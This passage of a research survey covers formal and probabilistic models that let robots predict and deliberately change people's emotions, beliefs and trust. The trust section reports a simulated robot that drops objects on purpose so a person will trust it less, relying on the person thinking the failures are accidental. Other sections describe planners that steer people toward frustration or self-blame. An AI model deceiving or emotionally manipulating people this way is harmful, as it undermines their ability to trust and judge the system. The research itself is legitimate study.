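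Carole Adam, Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin published a logic of emotions in 2009. It formalises the OCC model, a psychological theory in which actual consequences cause joy or distress, and uncertain prospects cause hope or fear. Their logic doesn't represent how strong an emotion is. *A logic of emotions* (Dastani and Lorini, 2012) adds intensity by giving beliefs and goals numerical strengths.

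As in a plausibility model, each world that a person considers possible has a rank, from 0 for the most plausible worlds up to a fixed maximum. The strength of a belief is the rank of the most plausible world in which it is false. The definition of fear then has three conditions:

```
Fear_i(a, l):   the person fears with intensity i
                that doing a will lead to l

B_h ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ l     she believes with strength h that she can do a
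                and that l will then be true
AvdG_k l        she wants to avoid l with strength k
Int_a           she intends to do a

where i = merge(h, k), h and k are at least 1,
and h is below the maximum
```

Suppose Ana intends to take a new pill, and ranks run from 0 to 4. The most plausible world in which the pill doesn't make her dizzy has rank 2, so she believes with strength 2 that it will make her dizzy. If she wants to avoid dizziness with strength 3, the intensity of her fear is merge(2, 3). Dastani and Lorini leave the merging function open because the right choice depends on the application. An average would give 2.5, and a product 6.

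The definition also implies that the robot can relieve her fear by weakening her belief that the pill will make her dizzy, making dizziness seem less bad, or persuading her not to take the pill.

Hope has the same definition, except that the person wants to achieve the outcome. If her belief has maximum strength, she is certain, and the emotion is joy or distress instead. Sadness is distress combined with certainty that she cannot prevent the outcome.

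Some ordinary fears don't meet these conditions, such as the fear of someone who dreads a plane crash but thinks it very unlikely. A belief has a strength of at least 1 only if it is true in all the most plausible worlds, so under this definition Ana fears dizziness only if she expects it.

Dastani and Lorini also describe how people cope once fear or distress reaches a certain intensity. If Ana believes that she could prevent the outcome by doing something else, she may drop her intention. Otherwise she may start to believe less strongly that the outcome will follow, which is wishful thinking, or to care less about it, which Dastani and Lorini call mental disengagement. In their example, a robot intends to move a heavy container and discovers that its battery is only half full. It is now certain to fail, which counts as distress, but half a charge is enough for a lighter container, so it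 reconsiders.

These rules would be useful to an agent that gives warnings. They predict that if the robot frightens Ana about a side effect and offers her no alternative, she may cope by no longer believing the warning.

However, every emotion in this logic is about the outcome of something the person intends to do. The logic therefore cannot represent Ana's alarm at the empty drawer, which results from something the robot did. Dastani and Lorini hope to add emotions about such events. Their logic also has no rules about which changes another agent may cause in a person's mind.

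### A language for mental change

In *Human Emotion Verification by Action Languages via Answer Set Programming*, Brännström and Nieves (2026) propose C-MT (Mind Transition Language) for writing such rules. C-MT is an *action language*, a formal language for stating which actions are possible and what they change. It extends C-TAID, an action language for biological systems. In C-TAID, one event can trigger or inhibit another.

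C-MT separates what an agent can observe from what it can't, and its own actions from the person's:

| | Outside the person's mind | Belonging to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Fluents | Environmental fluents, such as "the pills are in the cabinet" | Mental fluents, such as "Ana's sense of control is low" |
| Actions | The agent's actions, such as telling Ana where the pills are | Human actions, such as searching the flat |

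A mental fluent pairs a psychological dimension with a value, for example control with "low". The designer takes the dimensions from a psychological theory, and a mental state gives each dimension one value. Five kinds of law describe how these states change and what people do in them:

| Law | Meaning |
|---|---|
| action **influences** *m* if *g* | If the action occurs while *g* holds, the mental fluent *m* holds in the next state |
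| *g* **influences** *m* | Whenever *g* holds, *m* holds in the same state |
| *m* **facilitates** human action | While *m* holds, the person performs the action unless another law blocks it |
| *m* **contravenes** human action | While *m* holds, the person does not perform the action |
| *m* **forbids to cause** *n* | If *m* holds now, *n* may not hold in the next state |

For Ana, a designer might write the following laws, in which `goal_high` means that she thinks she can get what she wants:

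```
tell_location  influences        goal_high    if goal_low
control_high   facilitates       search_flat
control_low    contravenes       search_flat
goal_high      forbids to cause  goal_low
```

"Facilitates" has a stronger meaning here than in ordinary use. If Ana's sense of control is high and nothing blocks the action, she searches the flat in every trajectory the language permits. If her sense of control isn't high, she never searches it unless another law facilitates the search. In the program, a law that contravenes an action overrides one that facilitates it, so the model can't represent a person who is torn and might go either way.

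Brännström and Nieves acknowledge that the first four laws in the table mainly make C-TAID more convenient for describing minds. The "forbids to cause" law is new, and it restricts what may follow a mental state regardless of the action, so it also covers indirect effects. For example, the robot's remark about tidying might lead Ana to conclude that her pills are gone for good. The law rules out every trajectory in which her hopes fall, so the designer need not have foreseen that this remark could lower them.

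Together, the "forbids to cause" laws define a *belief graph*. Its points are the possible mental states, and an arrow connects one state to another if the laws permit the change. The states need not contain beliefs, despite the graph's name. The planner discards any trajectory that includes a forbidden change, so restrictions on Ana's mental states also limit what the robot may do in the flat.

A designer can then check whether a condition will hold after given actions at given times, either in at least one permitted trajectory or in all of them. A promise about someone's feelings requires the condition to hold in all of them.

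If every trajectory breaks a rule, no trajectory is permitted. Brännström and Nieves intend this, but it means that with the last of Ana's laws in force, the program can't represent her opening the empty drawer and losing hope, which is exactly what the robot should foresee. But the rules about forbidden changes are separate from the rest of the program, so the designer can leave them out when predicting what will happen and include them when choosing a plan.

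### How a law becomes a line of code

Brännström and Nieves translate C-MT into *answer set programming*, a form of logic programming in which each solution corresponds to one consistent set of facts, called an answer set. A rule has the form `A :- B`, which means "A is true if B is true". Without the declarations that list the fluents, actions and times, Ana's first law becomes:

```
holds(goal_high, T+1) :- holds(occurs(tell_location), T),
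                         holds(goal_low, T).
```

If the robot tells Ana the location at time T, while her goal consistency is low, then her goal consistency is high at time T+1. The last law becomes a rule with nothing in front of the symbol:

```
:- holds(goal_low, T+1), holds(goal_high, T).
```

Such a rule is an *integrity constraint*, which rejects any set of facts in which everything after the symbol is true. Here it serves as a transition constraint, which forbids one state from following another. Another rule keeps each fluent unchanged unless the program can derive its negation, which is the assumption used in STRIPS for the physical world. The program must also ensure that a new value replaces the old one, since Ana's control can't be both low and high.

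The translation differs from the formal definition when a law forbids several fluents. The definition rules out each of them, while the constraint rules out only the case where they all occur together. This doesn't affect the emotion model, because each of its laws forbids a single fluent.

A standard solver then searches for answer sets, each describing one complete trajectory. If there are none, it outputs "UNSATISFIABLE". With a fixed number of fluents and a fixed plan length, the search always ends, unlike a search through epistemic states, whose number has no limit.

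### Four appraisals, 108 states

To model emotions, Brännström and Nieves use a theory that the psychologist Ira Roseman published in 1996. Four appraisals make up a state:

- **Need consistency** can be low, undecided or high. Brännström and Nieves also describe it as the importance of the situation, and this reading fits their examples better.
- **Goal consistency** has the same three values and expresses how attainable the person's goal seems.
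- **Accountability** can lie with the person, someone else or the environment, or be undecided.
- **Control potential** can be low, undecided or high, depending on how easily the person thinks they can control the situation.

This gives 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 108 states. Brännström and Nieves attach the names of 16 emotions to some of them:

| Emotion | Need | Goal | Accountable | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
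| Anger | high | low | other | high |
| Frustration | high | low | environment | high |
| Sadness | high | low | environment | low |
| Fear | undecided | low | environment | low |
| Dislike | undecided | low | other | low |
| Regret | undecided | low | self | low |
| Distress | low | low | environment | low |
| Disgust | low | low | environment | high |
| Shame | low | low | self | high |
| Surprise | undecided | undecided | environment | undecided |
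| Hope | undecided | high | environment | low |
| Liking | undecided | high | other | undecided |
| Pride | undecided | high | self | undecided |
| Joy, relief | high | high | environment | undecided |
| Guilt | high | high | self | high |

Many of these emotions differ in a single appraisal. Suppose that the pills matter to Ana, she can't find them, she blames nobody, and she thinks she could find them if she kept looking. In the model, this is frustration. If she realises that the robot moved them, accountability shifts from the environment to someone else, and the state becomes anger. Brännström and Nieves had already used this pair of emotions in *Emotional Reasoning in an Action Language for Emotion-Aware Planning* to show how an agent can look back through an interaction and find the appraisal that made someone angry.

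If Ana has no idea where to look, her control is low and the model classifies her as sad. Most people would call her worried, but in the model fear requires need consistency to be undecided. If the robot tells her where the pills are, her goal consistency becomes high. If her control also rises to undecided and she still blames nobody, the model classifies her as relieved, which seems right. But she may also learn from the robot's remark who moved the pills, and the model has no name for the combination of high need consistency, high goal consistency, undecided control and someone else being accountable.

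Brännström and Nieves argue that the program should reason with the four appraisal values and that the names are there to help people read the states, so they don't consider the missing names a problem. For the same reason, it matters less that joy and relief are the same combination, although a planner with these four appraisals can't aim for one instead of the other.

To separate pleasant from unpleasant emotions, the model ranks appraisal values from low to undecided to high and compares need with goal. An emotion is strongly negative if need is higher than goal, and mildly negative if both are low. It is positive if goal is higher than need or if both are high. The rule works for anger and joy, but it makes shame milder than dislike and counts guilt as positive, because guilt combines high need with high goal.

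### Pleasant emotions or useful ones

The 108 states alone don't determine which changes an agent should be allowed to cause. Brännström and Nieves take two rival principles from research on how people regulate emotions. *Hedonic* regulation aims for more pleasant emotion and less unpleasant emotion. *Utilitarian* regulation aims for emotions that serve a longer-term purpose, even if they are unpleasant for a while. For example, anger can give people a greater sense of control, and fear can motivate them to pursue a goal. The two principles favour different appraisals:

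| Appraisal | Hedonic regulation favours | Utilitarian regulation favours |
|---|---|---|
| Need | High, but only if goal is high too | High |
| Goal | High | Low or undecided while need is high |
| Accountability | The environment | The person, or the environment if control is high |
| Control | High, if goal is at least as high as need | High |

Suppose Ana has to ring the pharmacy to complain about a wrong delivery. A hedonic agent would try to cheer her up first. A utilitarian agent might try to make her frustrated instead, because frustration combines high need with high control, which suits someone with a problem to solve. In the test runs, the utilitarian rules allowed a plan that led to frustration starting from any of the 16 named emotions.

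The hedonic program implements its principle as four restrictions. Need consistency may rise only if goal consistency is high, and goal consistency may not fall. High control may not follow a state in which goal consistency is low. It also may not follow a state in which goal consistency is undecided, need is high and accountability does not lie with the environment.

These rules have some odd effects. Because they don't let goal consistency fall, the robot couldn't tell Ana that the pharmacy has run out of her pills if the news would lower her hopes. The comment in the code mentions only decreases, but the code also prevents goal consistency from rising from low to undecided. Ana can therefore regain confidence only by going directly from low to high, and the program finds no plan from fear to surprise. It does find a plan from anger to guilt, because the rules don't treat guilt as unpleasant.

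The third restriction applies even to someone whose control is already high. An angry person has high control and low goal consistency, so their control has to drop at the next step. In the earlier paper, Brännström and Nieves give a plan that leads from anger through frustration and hope to joy. Its first step shifts accountability to the environment, which turns anger into frustration but leaves control high, so the 2026 rules would rule it out.

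The utilitarian program lets actions raise need and control to high but not lower them. Accountability can move only to the person or to the environment, and the environment can be accountable only if control was high in the previous state. This condition affects one of the program's plans, which moves a person from distress to frustration. The person starts with low control, so the plan first makes them blame themselves for something they had attributed to the environment, and repeats this for three steps. It then raises their control, shifts accountability back to the environment and finally raises need.

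### Six steps from fear to hope

Fear and hope differ only in goal consistency, which is low in fear and high in hope. The program nevertheless produces a plan of six steps under the hedonic rules:

| Step | Influence | Need | Goal | Accountable | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: fear | | undecided | low | environment | low |
| 1 | Control to undecided | undecided | low | environment | undecided |
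| 2, 3 and 4 | Control to undecided again | undecided | low | environment | undecided |
| 5 | Control to low | undecided | low | environment | low |
| 6: hope | Goal to high | undecided | high | environment | low |

The plan follows the hedonic principle, since need never rises, goal consistency never falls, and control never becomes high. But only the last step is necessary. The first step changes control, the next three change nothing, and the fifth returns the person to fear. Brännström and Nieves set the length at six to leave room for changes to all four appraisals, and C-MT requires at least one action at every step. The solver therefore fills all six steps with actions, and it has no criterion that favors fewer interventions.

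This padding is harmless in a table, but with a real person it would mean four attempts to increase their sense of control, followed by one to reduce it. The fifth step is included because the goal is hope, a combination of appraisals in which control is low. If the designer had asked only for high goal consistency, the person could have kept the greater sense of control. A planner that aims for a label can make someone worse off to match it, which supports the view that it should reason with the appraisals.

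The utilitarian rules allow no plan from fear to hope. Hope requires high goal consistency, which the rules forbid in any state that follows one with undecided or high need. Need must therefore be low before a person can reach hope, but a frightened person starts with undecided need, and another rule prevents it from falling to low.

Accountability and control create a second obstacle. Hope combines an accountable environment with low control. The environment can be accountable only if control was high one step earlier, but control can never fall from high to low. So even if a person could regain high goal consistency, they could not reach hope.

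These explanations follow the program's constraints, which differ from the formal rules that Brännström and Nieves print alongside them. Many of the formal rules are the reverse of the constraints. One forbids high goal consistency in the next state when need is undecided, which would rule out the last step of the hedonic plan. Another forbids control from rising from low to high, although utilitarian regulation favours high control.

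The printed constraints don't fully match the reported plans either. Under utilitarian rules, the program finds a plan from fear to regret that makes the person feel accountable six times in a row. Goal consistency stays low and need stays undecided, but one constraint forbids low goal consistency after undecided need. Anyone who wants to use the model would therefore do better to start from the program Brännström and Nieves published online and check what it permits.

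### What the four appraisals leave out

The model has no measure of intensity beyond its three values. If the appraisals behind mild unease and terror fall into the same categories, the model treats them as the same state, and a planner then can't count reducing a person's terror to unease as an improvement. Dastani and Lorini's definition would give the unease a lower number than the terror.

The model also doesn't record what an emotion is about. In Dastani and Lorini's account, fear always concerns a particular action and outcome, whereas in this model it is a combination of four values. The model could therefore represent Ana's fear of missing a dose and her fear of the robot as the same state, even though they call for different actions. Ana also has only one set of appraisals at a time, so when she learns where the pills are, she can't be both relieved that they are safe and angry that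 the robot moved them.

The steps of the plan are no easier to carry out, because a step such as "control to undecided" describes a result, and the robot still has to find something to say or do that will produce it. The cafeteria planner's steps were concrete actions, such as dimming the lights. In a sample dialogue, Brännström and Nieves do link kinds of utterance, such as endorsing what the person has said, to effects, but they assign these effects themselves.

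The effect of a sentence may also depend on more than the current appraisals. "You can always call me if you can't find something" might give one person a greater sense of control but make another feel helpless. In C-MT, a designer can add a condition for each case, but the designer has to know in advance which conditions matter.

Finally, the model doesn't represent how likely anything is. The value "undecided" describes Ana's appraisal, not the robot's doubt about it. Brännström and Nieves note that predictions about emotions become more uncertain as plans get longer. They see an advantage in a program that returns several solutions, because they think statistical methods reduce a decision to a single point and lose information. But statistical methods can also keep several possibilities open and, unlike a list of answer sets, give each a probability.

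The difference matters when the robot is unsure how Ana feels. If the designer leaves part of her initial state open, the program tries every way of filling it in, and each answer set contains a plan for one of these guesses. That plan may work only if the guess is right. The designer can instead require a plan to work for every guess, but this rules out any plan that fails for even one guess, however unlikely.

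## Mental states as hidden variables with probabilities

A robot that is unsure whether Ana saw it move her pills can consider both possibilities without treating them as equally likely. She probably saw if she was facing the cabinet, but she may well have missed it if she was reading. On the decision-theoretic view, an agent never observes a mind directly, so it should give each possible mental state a probability, revise these probabilities as evidence comes in, and choose the action with the best expected outcome. A plan that would fail if one unlikely guess about Ana were true can still be the best plan, provided the failure wouldn't be too harmful.

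### States, observations and rewards

The standard tool is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a model of choice over time when the agent knows the true state only by probabilities. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, define it by six components:

```
S   the possible states
A   the agent's actions
T   T(s, a, s'): the probability that action a in state s leads to s'
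Ω   the observations that the agent can make
O   O(s', a, o): the probability of observing o once a has led to s'
R   R(s, a): the reward for doing a in state s
```

The agent starts with a probability b(s) for each state. The literature calls this distribution the agent's belief, so here it is the robot's belief, not Ana's. After each action and observation, the agent updates it:

```
b'(s') = β × O(s', a, o) × [ sum over s of T(s, a, s') × b(s) ]
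```

The sum gives the predicted probability of each new state after the action. Multiplying by O gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and β rescales the results so that they add to 1. The new distribution summarises everything relevant in the history, so the robot doesn't have to store the history.

To choose an action, the agent compares expected rewards, now and later:

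```
U(b) = the highest value, over all actions a, of
       [ sum over s of b(s) × R(s, a) ]
       + γ × [ sum over o of Pr(o | a, b) × U(b after a and o) ]
```

The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Because of the second line, an agent may do something with no immediate benefit, either to learn more or to bring about a better state.

The definition allows each state to combine physical facts with Ana's mental state, for example "pills in the cabinet, Ana believes they are in the drawer". T then describes how a remark changes her mental state, and O describes how her behaviour reflects it.

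### Whether to tell Ana

Suppose Ana was reading in the kitchen when the robot moved her pills, and the robot puts the probability that she saw it at 60 per cent. The following costs are invented for illustration:

| | She saw the move | She missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tell her | 1 (an unneeded remark) | 0 |
| Say nothing | 0 | 9 (alarm at the empty drawer) |

If *p* is the probability that she saw, telling her has an expected penalty of *p*, and silence has an expected penalty of 9 × (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 0.9, so the robot should tell her unless it is at least 90 per cent sure that she saw. At 60 per cent, the expected penalty is 0.6 for telling her and 3.6 for silence. In general, the threshold is the penalty for alarm divided by the sum of the two penalties. If a missed dose were dangerous and the penalty for alarm were 99, the robot should tell her unless it was at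 least 99 per cent sure that she saw.

It may be better still to wait and watch her. Suppose that someone who saw the move has an 80 per cent chance of glancing at the cabinet within a minute, and someone who missed it has a 10 per cent chance:

```
She glances:     saw     0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48
                 missed  0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04    p = 0.48 / 0.52 = 0.92

She does not:    saw     0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12
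                 missed  0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36    p = 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.25
```

If the robot sees a glance, it stays silent. Otherwise, it tells Ana. The expected loss of this plan is 0.04 × 9 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.48, compared with 0.6 for speaking at once, so waiting is better unless Ana is already on her way to the drawer.

The transition function can also represent a hearer who doesn't always take in or accept what she hears. If a remark has only an 80 per cent chance of changing Ana's mind, there is a 20 per cent chance in the model that she still goes to the drawer, so it may be worthwhile for the robot to repeat the remark. Repetition has no benefit in the cognitive planners that assume a trusting hearer.

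### Estimating how much someone can remember

*Balancing the Mental Load* (van Sinttruije, Oliehoek and Oertel, 2026) tried this approach in a user study on a simple mental state, the number of items a person can hold in memory. An agent lists wires in a bomb-defusing game, and the player has to recall them. Listing too many wires overloads the player, while listing too few wastes time.

The hidden state consists of the player's capacity, from 3 to 10 items, and the trial number, from 1 to 12. The agent chooses how many wires to list and observes only whether the answer is correct. It earns 100 points for matching the player's capacity, loses 50 for exceeding it, and loses 10 for falling short. The transition probabilities are based on the assumption that capacity tends to grow over the first five trials as the player gets used to the task, drops when the stressful second half begins, and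 declines from fatigue at the end.

The study had 120 participants, 40 for each of three agents. The baseline agent added a wire after every correct answer and removed one after two failures in a row. Players made significantly fewer errors with the POMDP agent, although the average number of wires did not differ significantly. They also rated fewer trials as difficult, 282 out of 480 compared with 319.

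The POMDP agent's advantage appeared in the later trials. The published regression implies that a player's chance of answering correctly rose from about 41 per cent in the first trial to 83 per cent in the last with the POMDP agent, and fell from 75 to 34 per cent with the baseline. The POMDP agent starts with no information about the player's capacity, so it probably overloads some people at first. The baseline keeps adding wires until people fail. Part of the late gain may also come from the assumptions about stress and fatigue, which make the agent more cautious with everyone, rather than from what it learns about each player.

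### Building trust and reducing it

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) studies a robot that clears a table holding three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reaches for an object, a person can let it continue or step in and take the object. The person's trust in the robot affects this choice. Trust is the hidden part of the state, represented on a scale from 1 to 7.

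To learn how trust changes, Chen and colleagues had 222 people watch videos of the robot online, decide at each step whether to intervene, and rate their trust. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed, and the fall was steeper for people who had trusted it more. When a person intervened, their trust stayed the same or fell slightly.

The model of the person's decision has two steps. Trust determines how confident the person is that the robot will succeed with a particular object, and this confidence, *q*, determines whether they let it continue:

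```
P(let it continue) = S( q × reward for success
                        + (1 − q) × reward for failure )

where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))
```

Stepping in earns nothing. Putting three levels of confidence into the formula gives these predictions:

| Object | Success | Failure | Lets it continue if *q* = 50% | *q* = 75% | *q* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 62% | 68% | 71% |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 27% | 62% | 80% |
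| Glass | 3 | −9 | 5% | 50% | 86% |

The person's trust in the robot matters a great deal for the glass but hardly at all for a bottle. The planner therefore has the robot clear the bottles first and leave the glass until trust has grown. The comparison robot used a model in which the person's trust never changes, so it started with the glass, the most valuable object.

In an online experiment with 201 people, participants stepped in 54 per cent less often for the can and 31 per cent less often for the glass when the robot took their trust into account in its planning. In a laboratory experiment with a real robot and 20 people, the reductions were 100 per cent for the can and 71 per cent for the glass. The teams' total reward was significantly higher in both experiments. The robot had no access to the participants' trust ratings, so it relied on its own estimate of their trust.

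However, average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots. Chen and colleagues point out that early successes raise trust more than later ones, so participants who let the other robot take the glass at the start gained a lot of trust at once. A robot that always started with the bottles might have done as well as the planner. The experiments didn't include such a robot, so they show that the order matters but not that the robot has to estimate each person's trust.

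If the robot drops the glass nine times out of ten, letting it try is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 on average. The person should therefore step in, and trust becomes a problem because it makes them less likely to do so. Chen and colleagues simulated this case with a robot that could also fail on purpose, and lowered the reward for clearing a bottle to 0.3. The robot reaches for the can first to find out how much the person trusts it. If they let it continue, it deliberately fails with the bottles, which loses little reward, so that they will probably take over when it reaches for the glass.

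Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for a policy that maximised trust. Chen and colleagues conclude that more trust isn't always better, which is right when a robot is unreliable. But they did not test deliberate failure on people. The robot arm in their study couldn't speak, and a robot that can might tell people that it tends to drop glasses instead of failing on purpose.

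### Models that contain models

Deliberate failure works only if the person thinks it is accidental. Chen and colleagues assume that people won't expect the robot to deceive them, and their model represents a person's trust in the robot but not the person's beliefs about its purposes. If Ana suspected that the robot was dropping bottles to influence her, her trust might fall for a different reason, and she might no longer let it near her pills.

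Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's *interactive POMDP* can represent such suspicions. Each of its states combines a physical state with a model of the other agent. Some models describe simple habits, such as "Ana opens the drawer at eight every evening". Others, called *intentional* models, treat her as a rational agent with beliefs and preferences. Her beliefs can include probabilities about the robot, so the robot's model of Ana can contain her model of the robot.

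When Ana finds the drawer empty, the robot may have one model in which she suspects it of concealing the move and another in which she thinks it knew nothing about the move. If she asks the robot for help, the second model becomes more probable. An ordinary POMDP without a model of Ana would have to treat her behaviour as noise with fixed probabilities, so the robot could never learn what sort of person she is from how she behaves.

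The amount of computation grows quickly with the depth of the nesting. If the robot considers ten models of Ana, and each contains ten models of the robot, there are 100 combinations at the second level and 1,000 at the third. The robot also has to solve a planning problem for each intentional model to predict what that version of Ana would do. Even ten models is a simplification, since her probabilities can take infinitely many values.

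With unlimited nesting, a program can approach the best plan but never reach it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore define versions with a fixed depth, and *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) reduces the computation further by random sampling.

Pynadath and Marsella's (2005) social simulation system, *PsychSim*, also gives its agents models of one another. *Modeling Appraisal in Theory of Mind Reasoning*, by Si, Marsella and Pynadath, describes such agents in an interactive version of Little Red Riding Hood. Red might think there is a 40 per cent chance that the wolf wants to eat people. Each of the wolf's actions changes this probability. To choose her next action, she simulates the wolf's reply, her own reply to that, and so on for a fixed number of steps.

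By default, though, the agents predict others' behaviour using only the most probable model. Red would plan as if the wolf were harmless, because that model has a probability of 60 per cent, and ignore a 40 per cent chance of being eaten. This shortcut saves time but loses the main advantage of using probabilities. An author can tell the agents to consider the worst case instead.

In Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, an agent keeps one set of beliefs for itself and another for its partner. *Active inference* replaces reward with a quantity called expected free energy, which the agent tries to keep low:

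```
G =  − ln P(o | C)            low if the agent prefers observation o
     − information gain       low if the agent learns a lot from o
     + expected G of the steps that follow
```

C stands for the agent's preferences, and the agent averages over the observations it might make. Information also has value in its own right here, whereas in a POMDP with ordinary rewards it is valuable only if it leads to better rewards later.

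The agent predicts its partner's next action from what it thinks the partner believes and wants. For each likely action, it considers its own options, works out what both agents would then observe, and repeats the process for the next step. Pitliya and colleagues tested this on a three-by-three grid. In one task, two agents had to swap corners. When neither had theory of mind, both took the shortest route through the centre and got stuck there. When one had theory of mind, it expected the other to take the centre and went round it. In the other task, both agents knew of the same apple, and the agent with theory of mind left it to its partner and found another.

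These simulations involved no people. The agent knew its partner's goals from the start and could always see the partner's position. It had only first-order theory of mind. If both agents had used the method in the first task, each might have made way for the other and left the centre empty. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of agents. The agent also uses its model only to get out of its partner's way, and never tries to change what the partner believes.

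### Calculating feelings from probabilities

The appraisals of the previous section reappear in the work of Si and colleagues, but as results of a calculation. Their agents already estimate how well off each character is and what will probably happen next, and five appraisals follow from these estimates. Three of them show the idea:

- **Relevance** is the change in a character's utility (a measure of how well its goals are met) divided by its utility beforehand. A meal worth 10 matters ten times as much to a wolf with a utility of 1 as to one with a utility of 10.
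- **Control** is the probability that something will get the character out of trouble. After the wolf has eaten Granny, only the hunter can save her. If there is a 50 per cent chance that he is nearby and a 60 per cent chance that his shot kills the wolf, her control is 30 per cent.
- **Accountability** lies with whoever caused the event, unless someone coerced them. A character counts as coerced if every other option would have made it worse off and the chosen one did not.

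In an action language, the designer must write a law stating that telling Ana where her pills are increases her sense of control. Here the increase follows from the higher probability that she will find them. *Creating Affective Autonomous Characters Using Planning in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* similarly presents a POMDP-based model that derives 13 emotions partly from the probability that a character will reach its goal.

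*Affect Control Processes* (Hoey, Schröder and Alhothali, 2013) instead puts feelings into the hidden state. Its model, BayesACT, builds on affect control theory, a sociological theory in which people in the same culture largely share feelings about kinds of people and behaviour. Surveys measure these feelings on three scales that run from about −4.3 to 4.3: evaluation (bad to good), potency (weak to strong) and activity (calm to excited). A professor scores 1.7, 1.8 and 0.5, and a student 1.8, 0.7 and 1.2. So professors seem about as nice as students, but more powerful and less active.

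Events create temporary impressions that may differ from these lasting feelings. A professor who yells at a student seems less nice and more agitated than professors usually do. The theory measures the mismatch as *deflection*:

```
D = sum of w × (lasting feeling − temporary impression)²
```

The sum covers the three scales for the person acting, the behaviour and the person acted on, and the weights w are usually 1. If yelling changed the impression of the professor to −0.3, 1.4 and 1.9, the professor's part of the sum would be 4 + 0.16 + 1.96 = 6.12. According to the theory, people find deflection unpleasant and act to keep it low, which is why professors advise students more often than they yell at them.

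BayesACT turns this tendency into probabilities, so that behaviour becomes less likely as its deflection grows. The hidden state contains nine numbers for lasting feelings, nine for current impressions, and variables for the task. The agent is uncertain about all of them, including what kind of person it is dealing with, and learns during the interaction. It chooses what to do and how to do it. For example, a tutoring program can present the same exercise as a command, with scores of −0.1, 1.3 and 1.6, or as a suggestion, with scores of 1.8, 1.4 and 0.8. The agent's reward combines progress on the task with low deflection.

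One assistant helps people with Alzheimer's disease wash their hands. Its hidden state includes the person's awareness, which a prompt can change. The wording of the prompt also matters, because the model assumes that the task progresses more easily when deflection is low. Suppose Ana had dementia and still thought of herself as a senior nurse, as she once was. An order to use the soap would clash with that identity, but a polite suggestion might not. If the assistant were unsure how she sees herself, it could try a suggestion and learn from her response. However, the link between deflection and progress is a hypothesis of Hoey and colleagues, and Ana's feelings about nurses may differ from her culture's average.

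### Is the mind missing from the state?

Brännström and Nieves object that POMDP agents for modelling emotion have a state space "solely in the physical environment", which they think prevents the agents from reasoning about the causes of mental states or the changes between them. They cite *A Computational Model of Coping for Simulating Human Behavior in High-Stress Situations*, a 2021 paper by Nutchanon Yongsatianchot and Stacy Marsella. A later paper, *A Computational Model of Coping and Decision Making in High-Stress, Uncertain Situations* (2023), applies a model of this kind to decisions about hurricane evacuation. In that model, people reduce stress by changing their surroundings or their own beliefs.

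The decision-maker in such a model is the stressed person, not an agent trying to help. The model represents a mind even if its hidden states are purely physical, such as the path of the storm, because the person's probabilities about the storm are beliefs. An agent trying to influence this person has to include those probabilities in its own hidden state, as an interactive POMDP does.

The objection is wrong as a claim about POMDPs in general. In Chen and colleagues' model, every state includes both the objects on the table and a level of trust, and the planner chooses actions for their effect on that level. BayesACT does the same with feelings and awareness. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) also makes trust part of the hidden state, and adds requirements written in a temporal logic.

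Brännström and Nieves have a stronger case if they mean that these models represent little of the structure of a mental state. A single number for trust can't distinguish Ana's doubt about the robot's grip from her doubt about its honesty, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that several dimensions might be more accurate. A reward function can also penalise lowering someone's trust by deception, but a large enough gain elsewhere will outweigh the penalty, whereas a transition constraint rules the step out. Brännström and Nieves propose to add probabilities and weights to C-MT in future work.

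### Where the probabilities come from

Some designers take the probabilities from general psychology. Van Sinttruije and colleagues based their first model on research into practice, stress and fatigue, and used a pilot study with 31 people to set the highest capacity. They then fitted a second model to data from players of the game, but found no significant improvement over the first. They suggest that the first model may already have been broad enough for most players, or that the second fitted the earlier players too closely.

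Chen and colleagues learned their probabilities from people doing the task itself. Including trust improved the model's fit to people's choices only slightly, from a log-likelihood of −156.4 to −153.4 (higher is better), and the researchers attribute the poor fit of both versions to large differences between users. Affect control theory relies on surveys covering a few thousand words. Averages from a few dozen people have proved very stable, but they can still be wrong about an individual. Language models are another possible source, but in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) found that GPT-4 was unreliable in 2023 when they added irrelevant details to questions about how an observer would see a robot's behaviour.

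Designers usually set the rewards by their own judgement, and small changes to the rewards or probabilities can reverse a decision. After Ana's glance, the robot was 92 per cent sure that she had seen the move, just above the 90 per cent threshold for staying silent. If people who missed the move glance at the cabinet 15 per cent of the time instead of 10, the probability that she saw it falls to 89 per cent and the robot should speak. The robot should also speak if the penalty for alarm is 15 instead of 9, because the threshold then rises to 94 per cent.

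Errors this close to the threshold do little harm because the two choices have similar expected costs. At 89 per cent, the expected cost is 0.89 for telling her and 1.0 for staying silent. A confident mistake is much worse. If the designer gives a mental state a probability of zero, and no action in the model can lead to it, the update formula keeps it at zero whatever Ana does. A robot that rules out her having missed the move will still be sure that she knows where her pills are, even while she searches the drawer.

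## Language models that influence people without an explicit model of them

Every planner described so far needs a record of the person, such as a list of her beliefs, a set of appraisals or a table of probabilities. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue a conversation, doesn't need one. It generates the next message from what Ana has said so far, and that message may get her to take up tennis. Its network may well encode something about what she believes, but this isn't a model that a designer wrote and a planner searches. If such messages change minds as effectively as planned ones, explicit models may not be worth the trouble.

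### Predicting, planning and habit

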